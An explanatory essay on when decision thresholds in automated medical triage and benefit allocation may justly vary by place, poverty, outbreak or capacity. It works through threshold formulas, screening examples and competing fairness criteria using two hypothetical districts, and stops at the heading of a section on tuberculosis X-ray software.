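# The ethics of varying decision thresholds by place, poverty or outbreak in automated triage and benefit allocation

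## What a decision threshold is and why context might move it

Automated triage and benefit-allocation systems turn facts about a person into a score, which may be a predicted risk of disease, a laboratory reading or an index of household poverty. The decision, such as whether to refer a patient or pay a benefit, changes when the score crosses a threshold. A threshold is context-dependent if it varies with place, the poverty of an area, the presence of an outbreak or available capacity. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions, and the ethical question is when that is justified.

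Cholera surveillance has a rule of this kind that needs no computer. Where there is no outbreak, a living patient with acute watery diarrhoea is a suspected cholera case only if she is at least two years old and severely dehydrated, according to *Public health surveillance for cholera* (2024), by the Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC). During an outbreak, anyone with acute watery diarrhoea counts. A thirty-year-old woman who has acute watery diarrhoea without severe dehydration is therefore a suspected case in a town with a confirmed outbreak but not in a town with none. The label governs reporting and testing. Rehydration should not wait for a specimen, according to GTFCC's *Detecting & monitoring cholera outbreaks* (2025). The rule is stricter when there is no outbreak because frequent false alarms could overwhelm the surveillance system and make it worse at catching real outbreaks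 early, according to the World Health Organization's *Cholera Outbreak Toolbox* (2026).

### Deriving a threshold from harms

The base rate is the share of a population that has a given condition or need. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. In benefit programmes, an exclusion error leaves out someone in need, and an inclusion error admits someone who is not in need. Where a high score means high risk, lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many needless referrals to accept for each extra case found.

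That trade has a simple formula. Let B be the value of finding a true case, meaning how much better off a sick person is with a referral than without one. Let C be the harm of a needless referral to a healthy person. For someone whose risk is p, referral brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when

p > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If the two are equal it is 50%.

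The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine, with a single threshold for treatment in 1975 and then, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a pair of thresholds for cases where a test is available. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and uses the test result to decide in between. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) showed in *The threshold model revisited* that the method counts the same harm twice when the disease is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. They also added a term for patients who weigh the harms of treatment more or less heavily than those of the disease.

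Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, applied the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measured harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they find it, and 5 if they operate needlessly on a benign tumour. The benefit of finding a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold the model has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 39%. Minimising the number of errors in the same data would instead give a threshold of 31%, with a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 15%. That choice treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation, a view hardly anyone would defend. Wynants and colleagues also warn that good figures for harms and benefits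 are scarce and may not apply in other places or at other times, so they think a universal threshold is usually unachievable.

### What an outbreak changes

An outbreak raises the base rate of a disease. Suppose a pattern of symptoms appears in half of the people who have the disease and a tenth of those who do not. The table shows 1,000 patients in each of two towns, assuming B is nine times C.

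| | No outbreak | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 10% |
| Sick people with the pattern | 5 of 10 | 50 of 100 |
| Healthy people with the pattern | 99 of 990 | 90 of 900 |
| Risk for a person with the pattern | 5/104, about 5% | 50/140, about 36% |
| Decision at a 10% threshold | Do not refer | Refer |
| Net value of referring everyone with the pattern, in units of C | (5 × 9) − 99 = −54 | (50 × 9) − 90 = +360 |

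Both towns have the same 10% risk threshold, and the symptoms are equally informative in each. Only the base rate differs, and the decision changes once the base rate passes about 2%.

*Oral Fluid Testing during 10 Years of Rubella Elimination, England and Wales* reports that the combination of rash, fever and swollen lymph nodes had a sensitivity of 51% and a false-positive rate of 45% for rubella, and that neither varied significantly by year. Yet 20% of people with those symptoms had rubella in the epidemic years 1995–1998, compared with 1% from 1999 to mid-2003. The symptoms were nearly as common in people without rubella as in people with it, so almost all of the difference must have come from the base rate.

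Many systems produce a raw score, such as a count of symptoms or an abnormality score for an X-ray, which is not a probability at all. With a raw score, the threshold has to differ between the two towns merely to keep one risk standard. At a base rate of 1%, a finding must be eleven times likelier in the sick before it brings the risk to 10%. At a base rate of 10%, a patient is at the threshold before anyone has examined her. One raw threshold for both towns would mean two risk standards, a problem that tuberculosis programmes meet when they install the same X-ray software at different sites. (A single risk standard can still leave two districts with different error rates, which some people consider unfair in itself.)

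A risk score avoids this only while it stays calibrated. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives two checks that need only observed outcomes. Using the score beats referring nobody if the share of true cases among the people referred is above the threshold. It beats referring everybody if the share among the people not referred is below the threshold. If a score lags behind a growing outbreak, its risk estimates are too low, and the people not referred may include so many cases that referring everybody would have done better. If its operators raise the estimates and forget to lower them after the outbreak, the people referred may include so few cases that referring nobody would have done better.

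Seasonal malaria shows how both the base rate and the harms affect the decision to treat. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated thresholds for rural Burkina Faso. Among patients aged five or over, malaria accounted for 1.7% of fevers in the dry season and 25.1% in the rainy season. Counting only deaths, the threshold for treating these patients was 7.1%, so a patient with fever would fall below it in the dry season and above it in the rainy season. When a rapid test is available, the rainy-season patient falls between the two thresholds of 3% and 60.9%, and treatment should depend on the test result. For children under five, the treatment threshold was only 0.3%, because untreated malaria killed an estimated 3.7% of the children who had it, compared with 0.14% of older patients.

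Bisoffi and colleagues then added costs to the calculation. With the recommended drug at €2 a course and an averted death valued at €3,150, the threshold for older patients rose to 52.5%, and the September patient no longer qualified for that drug. With an older combination at €0.14, the threshold was 10.3%, and she qualified for treatment again. They call putting a price on a death "obviously distasteful" but argue that any health service with finite resources does so implicitly. They also note that thresholds for most diseases are higher in low-income countries for this reason. Context can therefore move a threshold against the poor as well as in their favour. Because the formula takes prices and budgets as given, the threshold alone doesn't show when this has happened.

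They also note that transmission rises and falls gradually, so it may be impossible to fix dates on which the policy should change. The cholera rules deal with this by setting a separate threshold for changing the definition. An outbreak is probable if, for example, three to seven suspected cases have rapid tests within 14 days and three are positive. It is confirmed once a laboratory confirms one locally acquired case, and it ends after at least four weeks in which every suspected case tests negative.

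### Thresholds that capacity sets

Many services set the threshold by capacity rather than by weighing harms. A clinic with 40 free places takes the 40 patients with the highest scores, and the fortieth patient's score is the threshold. The threshold moves whenever the number of places changes or sicker people join the queue, even if nothing has changed for that patient.

In bowel-cancer screening, capacity can greatly change the threshold. The screening test measures blood in a stool sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, and people above the threshold go on to a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT)*, compared the thresholds of programmes in 30 countries, which ranged from 8.5 in Flanders to 120 in England, and attributed the variation largely to differences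 in colonoscopy capacity. They applied those thresholds to 7,398 people in Germany who had all had both the test and a colonoscopy. Per 100,000 people screened, 687 of 700 cancers would be found with 17,598 colonoscopies at the Flemish threshold, compared with 389 cancers and 2,636 colonoscopies at the English one. The English figure is rough because only 54 of the participants had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of cancers found, is 41% to 69%.

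In 2014, the Netherlands began its screening programme with a threshold of 15 micrograms, then raised it to 47 within months because referrals exceeded the colonoscopies it could provide. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, followed both groups through the next round. Screening found cancers or advanced precancerous growths in 52.6 per 1,000 of the people who had started under the lower threshold and 45.6 per 1,000 of those who had started under the higher one. The second round found some of the growths missed under the higher threshold, but not all.

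In the United Kingdom, a bowel screening result of 100 leads to further tests in Scotland and Wales, where the threshold is 80, but not in Northern Ireland or the parts of England where it is still 120. England is phasing in the threshold of 80 by March 2028 to give screening centres time to recruit staff. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) cites University of Sheffield modelling in which the lower threshold produces 36% more positive results a year and, after 25 years, 867 fewer deaths a year. The committee considers 20 the optimal threshold, as Cancer Research UK reports, and wants the programme to work towards it as capacity allows.

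An outbreak can also reduce capacity. When Dutch bowel screening restarted in June 2020 after a COVID-19 interruption, it had only 35% of the usual colonoscopy capacity, according to *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity*. An epidemic can thus make more people worth referring for one disease while leaving fewer places for patients with another.

Capacity and harm overlap as grounds for setting a threshold. Wynants and colleagues point out that when waiting lists are long, a needless referral also delays someone who needs the place, which raises C and therefore the threshold. If the score of the last person admitted corresponds to a risk above the harm-based threshold, the service is turning away people it could help. If that risk is below the threshold, the service would do more good by leaving some places empty.

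### Reasons for a threshold to vary

Five reasons can lie behind a context-dependent threshold, and real systems often mix them.

- The score means something different there. A raw score that goes with a 5% risk in one town may go with 36% in another, and moving the threshold keeps the risk standard the same.
- Harms or benefits differ. Missing a case does more damage where the patient cannot easily come back or will infect a crowded household. A needless referral does more where it costs a day's travel and a day's wages.
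- Capacity differs, so the last free place goes to a person with a higher score in one hospital than in another.
- The worse-off have a claim to priority. On this view the same medical benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. If a health service counts benefits to people in a poor district at one and a half times their usual value, B rises from 9C to 13.5C and the threshold falls from 10% to about 7%.
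- A government has made a budgetary or political choice, such as a fixed number of grants for each region, and the threshold follows from it.

The contextual reasons for moving a threshold can conflict. A poor district may have more disease, which is a reason to lower the threshold on a raw score, but it may also have fewer beds and a longer journey to hospital, which are reasons to raise it.

The reasons for moving a threshold also need different kinds of support. Local data can show whether a score means something different in a district and can help estimate harms, but it can't settle how much extra weight a poor person's benefit should carry. If an official defends a lower threshold as a technical correction when the real motive is priority for the poor, critics may refute the technical claim, and the official will have offered no argument for the moral one.

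Giving priority to the poor is also difficult because a system seldom has data on how poor a given person is. It relies instead on a proxy, such as a postcode, that stands in for income. A common proxy is a deprivation index, which uses census data to measure how poor an area is and gives everyone living there the same score. The lower threshold then benefits well-off residents of poor areas but excludes poor residents of rich ones.

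### Adding points instead of moving the threshold

Some systems leave the threshold alone and add points to a person's score because of disadvantage. This is a priority adjustment, and it has the same effect as a separate threshold. If the threshold is 60 and residents of the poorest areas receive 5 extra points, a resident of those areas qualifies with an original score of 55 or more. A threshold of 55 for those areas would admit the same people.

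When capacity sets the threshold, adding points to the scores of people from the poorest areas is still equivalent to giving them a lower threshold, but it can also raise the threshold for everyone else. The extra points lift some people above others, so the score needed for the last place may rise from 60 to, say, 62. Residents of the poorest areas then need 57 before adjustment, and everyone else needs 62. The policy sets the five-point gap, but the two thresholds depend on the scores of everyone in the queue.

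Adding points to a risk score changes what the number means. A 7% risk with three percentage points added looks like a 10% risk, and a doctor who reads it that way will misinform the patient. If the score is also used to decide how urgently to see someone or which ward to use, the added points affect those decisions too, whereas a separate threshold affects only the decision it was set for. For that single decision, the two methods select the same people, so anyone who accepts one method but rejects the other needs a reason like these.

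## One threshold or two, worked through for two districts

Two imaginary districts, one poor and one rich, have 1,000 residents each. A clinic that serves both wants to find everyone with a certain disease and has a calibrated risk score for every resident. The score takes only three values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Risk score | Poor district: people | Poor district: cases | Rich district: people | Rich district: cases |
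|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 800 | 40 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 150 | 30 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 95 |

Suppose the benefit of finding a case is nine times the harm of a needless referral, which puts the threshold at 10%, and the clinic has a place for everyone above it. The clinic refers 600 people from the poor district and finds 180 of the 200 cases, a sensitivity of 90%, but it also refers 420 of the 800 healthy residents, a false-positive rate of 52.5%. It refers 200 people from the rich district and finds 55 of the 95 cases, a sensitivity of 58%, with a false-positive rate of 16% (145 of 905).

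The clinic has treated people with the same risk the same way, but both districts could still complain. A sick person in the rich district is about four times as likely to go without a referral as a sick person in the poor one, while a healthy person in the poor district is more than three times as likely to make a pointless trip as a healthy person in the rich one.

### What the fairness criteria require

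Much of the vocabulary for such complaints comes from a dispute about American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims were true, and researchers soon had a list of criteria that a score or a threshold might meet. Here is how the shared 10% threshold does on those criteria.

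| Criterion | What must match between districts | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Share of cases among people with a given score | Matches | Matches |
| Predictive parity | Share of cases among people referred | 30% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 90% | 58% |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 90% and 52.5% | 58% and 16% |
| Balance | Average score of the sick, and of the healthy | 33.5% and 16.6% | 21.6% and 8.2% |
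| Statistical parity | Share of residents referred | 60% | 20% |

Predictive parity fails slightly even though the score is calibrated, because the mix of risk levels above the threshold differs between the districts. A third of the people referred from the poor district have a 50% risk, compared with a quarter of those from the rich one.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their lending example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. They reject statistical parity because even a perfect predictor would violate it. A clinic that knew exactly who was sick would refer 200 people from one district and 95 from the other, which does not seem unfair. Statistical parity would also allow a clinic to choose carefully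 in one district and at random in the other, as long as it referred the same number from each.

### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can combine calibration within groups with balance among both the sick and the healthy in only two situations: the groups have equal base rates, or prediction is perfect. A few lines of algebra show why. Let b be a district's base rate, y the average score of its sick residents and x the average score of its healthy ones. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so by + (1 − b)x = b, and therefore

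x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b).

The fraction b/(1 − b) is 0.25 in the poor district and about 0.105 in the rich one. If x and y must be the same in both districts, the equation can hold in both only when y is 1 and x is 0, so every sick person scores 100% and every healthy person scores 0%.

A similar equation governs decisions at a threshold. Writing v for the share of cases among the people referred, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives it as

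false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × sensitivity.

For the poor district this is 0.25 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.9 = 0.525, as counted above. If v is equal in two groups with different base rates, sensitivity and the false-positive rate cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At any threshold where Northpointe's defence held exactly, there had to be some gap in error rates, and changing the threshold could not have removed it.

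When districts have different base rates, requiring statistical parity as well as equalised odds makes the clinic's referrals no better than a lottery. The share of a district that the clinic refers is b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false-positive rate, where b is the district's base rate. If b differs between districts but the share, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate all match, then sensitivity must equal the false-positive rate, so the clinic refers sick people at the same rate as healthy ones.

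These results concern exact equality, but near-equality is also constrained. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that if a score is calibrated over the whole population, miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total. That total is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the cases and its share of the healthy. The poor district has 68% of the cases and 47% of the healthy people, and the mean squared error is 0.104, so the total is about 0.022. The score is calibrated in each district, so all of this is imbalance. Any adjustment that removed the imbalance without changing the accuracy would turn it into miscalibration.

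A more accurate score, however, shrinks the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness software on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and also enlarged the total, because they lost accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin point out that imbalances in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not prove that nobody has a grievance.

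### The same districts with 250 places

Suppose the clinic now has room for only 250 of the 800 people above the threshold. If it ranks everyone by risk, it gives the places to the 200 poor residents and 50 rich residents whose risk is 50%, and finds 125 cases. Every other way of dividing the places finds fewer. The figures below assume that the clinic takes the people at highest risk first within each district, draws lots among people with equal scores, and finds as many cases as its chosen criterion allows.

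| Rule for 250 places | Places, poor | Places, rich | Cases found | Sensitivity, poor | Sensitivity, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 200 | 50 | 125 | 50% | 26% |
| Equal sensitivity | 149 | 101 | about 110 | 37% | 37% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 135 | 115 | about 106 | 34% | 40% |
| Equalised odds | 139 | 111 | about 102 | 35% | 35% |
| Equal number of places | 125 | 125 | about 102 | 31% | 42% |
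| Lottery among all 2,000 | 125 | 125 | about 37 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In the equal-sensitivity row, both districts have the same sensitivity, s. Finding 200s cases in the poor district takes 400s places, because half of the people at 50% are cases. In the rich district, the first 25 cases take 50 places, and each one after that takes five because the clinic is now drawing from people at 20%, so the district needs 475s − 75 places in total. The two districts have 250 places between them, so 400s + 475s − 75 = 250, which gives s = 325/875, or about 37%.

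Equalised odds is an exception to taking the highest risks first. The score separates sick from healthy better in the rich district, so the clinic must give up some of that accuracy, for instance by allocating a few of its places there by lot. The clinic then finds about 33 cases with its 111 places, when it could have found 37. Hardt and colleagues openly accept this kind of loss, since their criterion is meant to penalise a predictor that works well for only one group.

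Equal sensitivity moves about 51 places from the poor district to the rich one, which may surprise readers who expect fairness criteria to protect the disadvantaged. This happens because equal sensitivity compensates the group whose cases are hardest to identify. In the rich district, 40 of the 95 cases are among the 800 people at 5% risk, where the score can hardly pick them out. Only 20 of the poor district's 200 cases are at that risk level.

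### The case for a single threshold

When each district gets an equal number of places, the clinic at the margin turns away 75 poor residents with a 50% risk and takes 75 rich residents with a 20% risk. Each exchange loses 0.3 of a case on average, so the 75 exchanges account for the roughly 22 cases lost. Anyone who defends the rule has to be able to explain it to the poor residents who were turned away.

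*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this formally. The paper concerns detention before trial, where the decision is a burden on the person, but the same reasoning applies here. With no fairness constraint, a decision-maker does the most good by applying the harm-based threshold to everyone. A decision-maker who insists on statistical parity or equal false-positive rates does best with a separate threshold for each group, for example detaining white defendants at a risk of 10% and Black defendants only at 20%. The best rule under either constraint generally does less good than the best rule without one.

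The argument by Corbett-Davies and colleagues is also egalitarian. They write that under one threshold everyone is "held to the same standard", which is an old and respectable idea of equality. This is why a single threshold is the natural starting point and why anyone who wants two should give a reason.

Most replies to the theorem challenge its assumptions. It assumes that each person's true risk is known, but a clinic has only an estimate. It also assumes that the burdens and benefits are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that they could relax this assumption without changing the result much, but once the burdens differ between people, so do the thresholds. Finally, the theorem covers only what they call immediate utility, which excludes long-term effects. If pointless trips teach people in the poor district to ignore the clinic's letters, a false-positive rate of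 52.5% will do harm next year that the threshold formula doesn't count.

Hardt and colleagues also reply with an argument about incentives. Under a single threshold, the people whose outcomes a score predicts badly bear the burden of its mistakes. Under equal opportunity, the decision-maker bears more of that burden and can reduce it only by predicting better. The clinic that found 15 fewer cases under equal sensitivity would have a motive to learn what distinguishes the 40 hidden cases in the rich district from their 760 healthy neighbours. This argument is sensible where the clinic can get better data, but where it can't, the clinic just finds fewer cases.

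### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Philosophers have asked whether the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rates are a wrong or only a side effect of who lives where. Elzayn and Goldin explain the intuitions behind calibration and balance. Without calibration, two people with the same score would face different true risks, so a decision that the score justifies for one would be less justified for the other. Balance matters because people who are alike in the relevant respect, here being sick or healthy, should be treated alike wherever they live.

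Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), argues that of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. He imagines two rooms of people, each person holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts each toss from the label alone. Nobody has grounds for complaint, but with the right mix of coins in each room, the algorithm violates the other criteria. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require any criterion that a perfectly fair procedure can violate.

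In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), Robert Long similarly argues that equality of false-positive rates is morally irrelevant. Suppose 800 people with a 5% risk, 40 of them sick, move into the poor district, and the clinic refers the same people as before. The district's false-positive rate falls from 52.5% to 27%, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. No resident has gained or lost anything, so it is hard to believe that the clinic has become fairer to the healthy and less fair to the sick.

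Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives a limited defense of using error rates to assess fairness. She argues that calibration concerns what one should believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns how one treats them. In her view, a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself.

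Her position seems the most useful of the three for someone running a clinic. Hedden's coins are correctly labelled, and nobody became poor or sick by being in a particular room. In a real clinic, the scores may be wrong, and people may be poor or sick because of where they live. A gap in error rates can arise because the districts have different mixes of risk, as they do here, or because the score is wrong about one of them, and the gap looks much the same either way. It is therefore a reason for the clinic to investigate before moving a threshold.

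### When the score reads too low in the poor district

Suppose the clinic finds that poor residents see doctors less often, so their records leave out much of their illness. Their scores are therefore half their true risk: people whose risk is 5%, 20% or 50% now score 2.5%, 10% or 25%. The 400 residents at 20% true risk no longer score above the shared threshold of 10%. The clinic misses 80 cases it would have found, and sensitivity in the poor district drops from 90% to 50%.

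Setting the poor district's threshold on the score at 5% corrects this. It refers the same 600 people that a correct score would refer at a threshold of 10%. The two districts then have different score thresholds but the same risk standard, so a supporter of the single threshold should welcome the change. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise observe that if a score is not calibrated within each group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

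The clinic would have trouble detecting this error because it would normally test calibration by comparing scores with recorded diagnoses. If the records miss half the illness in the poor district, about 10% of the people who score 10% will have a recorded diagnosis, even though about 20% are ill, and the score will look well calibrated. To find the error, the clinic would have to test a random sample of residents, regardless of their scores or whether they had ever visited a doctor.

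Thin records can also do damage that no threshold can repair. Suppose the poor district's records are too thin to distinguish high-risk residents from low-risk ones, so everyone there is scored at the district's average risk of 20%. The score is still calibrated. With 250 places, the 50 rich residents at 50% come first, and the remaining 200 places are assigned by lottery among 1,150 people at 20%. The clinic finds 65 cases instead of 125, and in the poor district about 35 instead of 100. A lower threshold there would give the district more of the places, but the clinic could only identify which residents should get them with better records or a cheap first test.

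### Extra weight for the worse-off

Priority for the worse-off can justify two thresholds even when the score is right. If the clinic gives finding a case in the poor district three times the weight, B there rises from 9C to 27C, and the threshold falls to 1/28, or about 3.6%. Everyone in the poor district is now above the threshold, so the clinic makes 400 more referrals and finds 20 more cases.

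At ordinary values, that change produces a net loss: 20 × 9 − 380 = −200, in units of C. With the extra weight, it produces a net gain: 20 × 27 − 380 = +160. The loss becomes a gain at a weight of about 2.1, so the decision depends heavily on a number that no data can supply. The change also widens the gaps in error rates, since the poor district's sensitivity and false-positive rate both reach 100%. Priority for the worse-off therefore conflicts with equality of error rates here, although people often treat them as a single aim called equity.

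The calculation triples the benefit to the 20 poor residents who turn out to be sick but not the harm to the 380 who don't. If that harm falls on the residents themselves, as lost wages or an unpleasant test, consistency seems to require tripling it too. The threshold then becomes 3C/(3B + 3C), which is 10% again. Giving the poor extra weight lowers the threshold only to the extent that someone else, such as the health service, bears the cost of needless referrals.

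Scarcity removes this difficulty but sharpens the conflict. With 250 places and a weight of three, a poor resident at 20% risk counts for more than a rich resident at 50%, so all 250 places go to the poor district and the clinic finds 110 cases. Equal sensitivity also finds about 110. Each rule finds 15 fewer cases than a single threshold would. Weighting moves about 50 places to the poor district, while equal sensitivity moves about 50 away from it.

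### Work from 2026 on fixed capacity

Most older papers on fairness criteria assume that a decision-maker can refer everyone the chosen rule selects. Several papers from 2026 drop that assumption.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies what happens when a predictor knows more about one group than another, as it might if one group had better medical records. The work is theoretical and uses simulated scores. It proves that equal opportunity, which requires equal sensitivity in both groups, can then reduce the number of cases found by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have 100 cases each, and there are 100 places. The score identifies the sick with certainty in the first group but gives everyone in the second a 10% risk. Ranking by risk finds 100 cases. Requiring equal sensitivity gives 91 places to the second group and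 finds 18 cases in total. The loss is larger when the disease is rarer.

Bachmat and Livni Navon prefer proportional fairness, a rule from economics and operations research that, with two groups of equal size, maximises the product of the numbers of cases found in each. It always finds at least half as many cases as ranking by risk would. In the small example it splits the places evenly and finds 55 cases. In the poor and rich districts it would give them about 163 and 87 places respectively and find 114 cases, shifting places in the same direction as equal sensitivity but shifting fewer. They also propose measuring the cases found in each group as a share of those that would be found if the group received every place. Equalising that share carries the same guarantee for two groups, but protection against the worst case does not necessarily improve the result in an ordinary one. In the two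 districts it would find about 107 cases, fewer than plain equal sensitivity.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how scarcity affects the gap between groups. It compares strict ranking, which serves the highest category in full before moving to the next, with a rule that reserves a fixed share of places for each category. Under ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places run out, while fixed shares keep the ratio between categories constant as long as no category has more places than people. In the two districts, the ratio grows modestly. With 800 places, 60% of poor residents and 20% of rich ones get a referral, a ratio of three. With 250 places, the figures are 20% and 5%, a ratio of four. But the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15, so someone reporting on the policy could truthfully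 say that inequality had risen or that it had fallen.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, also model the score's accuracy. They assume that the scores of two groups follow bell curves with averages a distance Δ apart. The ratio of the groups' chances of clearing the threshold then grows roughly as exp(t × ρ × Δ), where t is the threshold that scarcity imposes and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the score follows the underlying risk. The ratio grows with t because, far out in the tail, the curve with the higher average is many times higher than the other. Noise in the score lowers ρ, which reduces the ratio and lets in more of the lower-scoring group.

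They checked this on two sets of real data, in each case supposing that there were places for 5% of people.

- In Toronto they used 37,201 case notes on 583 families from a child-welfare agency. A language model judged whether each note recorded progress toward the family's goals, and a family's score was the share of notes without progress. The top 5% contained 9.1% of the families served by inner-city teams and 3.2% of the others.
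- In American cancer records covering 118,662 white and 16,820 Black patients with breast cancer, they predicted the risk of dying within five years. The selection rates were 8.8% for Black patients and 4.5% for white patients.

The Toronto figures are rough because five per cent of 583 families is only 29. Moon and colleagues varied accuracy by adding random noise to one score in each dataset rather than comparing better and worse models, so the effect of accuracy follows largely from how they set up the test.

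It is also unclear whether Moon and colleagues have found a trap. In the cancer data, accurate ranking helps Black patients, who had the higher predicted risk, and in the two districts it helps the poor. Moon and colleagues say their result holds whether selection is a benefit or a burden and whichever group is ahead, but what to conclude from it depends heavily on both. A clinic would hope to see more places go to the district with more disease. Child welfare is a more open question, since a family may not regard extra attention from the agency as a benefit. Their finding is also compatible with Elzayn and Goldin's finding that accuracy reduces unfairness, because the two papers measure different things. A lottery gives the two districts equal chances, while ranking by risk gives the poor district four times the chance of the rich one. If the clinic could identify the sick with certainty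 and drew lots among them, the ratio would fall to 2.1, the ratio of cases, and the gap in sensitivity would vanish.

As a remedy, they suggest making the ranking deliberately imprecise by putting everyone above some score into one band and drawing lots within it. If the clinic did this with everyone above 10%, the poor district would get about 188 places instead of 200, and the number of cases found would fall from 125 to 73. That is a very large loss for moving 12 places, though a narrower band would reduce it. They also advise reporting how the gap between groups would change if the budget shrank, which would take almost no extra work.

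In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) use one threshold for everybody, partly because American law forbids different thresholds by race or sex in fields such as hiring. Their method weights missed cases, false positives and the gap in sensitivity between groups, then finds the threshold with the lowest weighted sum. If that threshold would refer too many people, capacity sets the threshold instead. They tested the method on census income data, COMPAS and diabetes records, with capacity for 25% of people. Capacity set the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 runs, but this figure depends on the weights they tried. It did so in 32% of runs when missed cases had a weight of 0.5, and in all runs when they had a weight of three or more.

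Their method found 70% of the positive cases in the income data, 41% in COMPAS and 44% in the diabetes records. The version of equalised odds they compared it with found 24% to 26%, no better than a lottery, and their version of statistical parity found as little as 0.6%. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that strict fairness rules fail when capacity is tight. The comparison is weak because their version of statistical parity referred only 0.9% of people in the diabetes data when it could have referred 25%, which left nearly all the places empty. Equalised odds also does better in the two districts, where it finds about 102 cases and a lottery finds 37. Singh and colleagues themselves describe these comparison rules as heuristics, and they grant that separate thresholds for each group might do better on both accuracy and fairness.

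Their results show a limit of the single threshold. In the COMPAS data, raising the weight on equality from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the gap in sensitivity between the two groups from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but it also cut overall sensitivity from 32.5% to 26.2%. A single threshold that already fills every place can only be raised, so the gap narrowed because fewer people in each group got a place.

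### Thresholds that follow each patient's attitude

These rules all set a threshold for a district or for everyone, but it could instead be set for each patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) reports that the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors favour this approach for diagnostic AI. A threshold that a programmer fixes in advance ignores the fact that some patients most fear a missed cancer while others most want to stay out of hospital. Creel and her colleagues also reject software that sets a personal threshold automatically, because it leaves out the doctor's judgement. They want the software to show the doctor the probability of disease, and the doctor to decide after considering the patient's answers to a short questionnaire. The threshold might be 90% for a patient who is averse to treatment and much lower for one who fears a missed diagnosis.

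The threshold formula allows for this, since B and C can be the patient's own valuations. Two neighbours with a 20% risk could then rightly get different decisions because they value the outcomes differently, and two people with the same risk and valuations would get the same decision in either district. The clinic would not need to guess anyone's circumstances from their address.

Attitudes depend partly on circumstances, however. A poor resident may tell the doctor that she would rather not be referred because the trip would cost her a day's pay. If the doctor respects her answer, she goes without a test that a richer woman with the same fears about her health would have. Paying her for the day off might serve her better than a higher threshold.

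With 250 places the proposal has a more basic problem, because each referral now takes a place from someone else. Suppose 50 anxious rich residents with a 5% risk ask for places, and the clinic gives them places that would have gone to 50 rich residents with a 50% risk. The clinic then finds two or three cases with those places instead of 25. The anxious patients have weighed the harms to themselves correctly, but the people who lose their places had no say. Patients would also soon learn which questionnaire answers led to a referral. A patient's attitude can still count as a reason not to refer. Someone at 50% risk who would rather not know can decline, and the place passes to the next person in the queue.

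## Tuberculosis X-ray software with a threshold for each site

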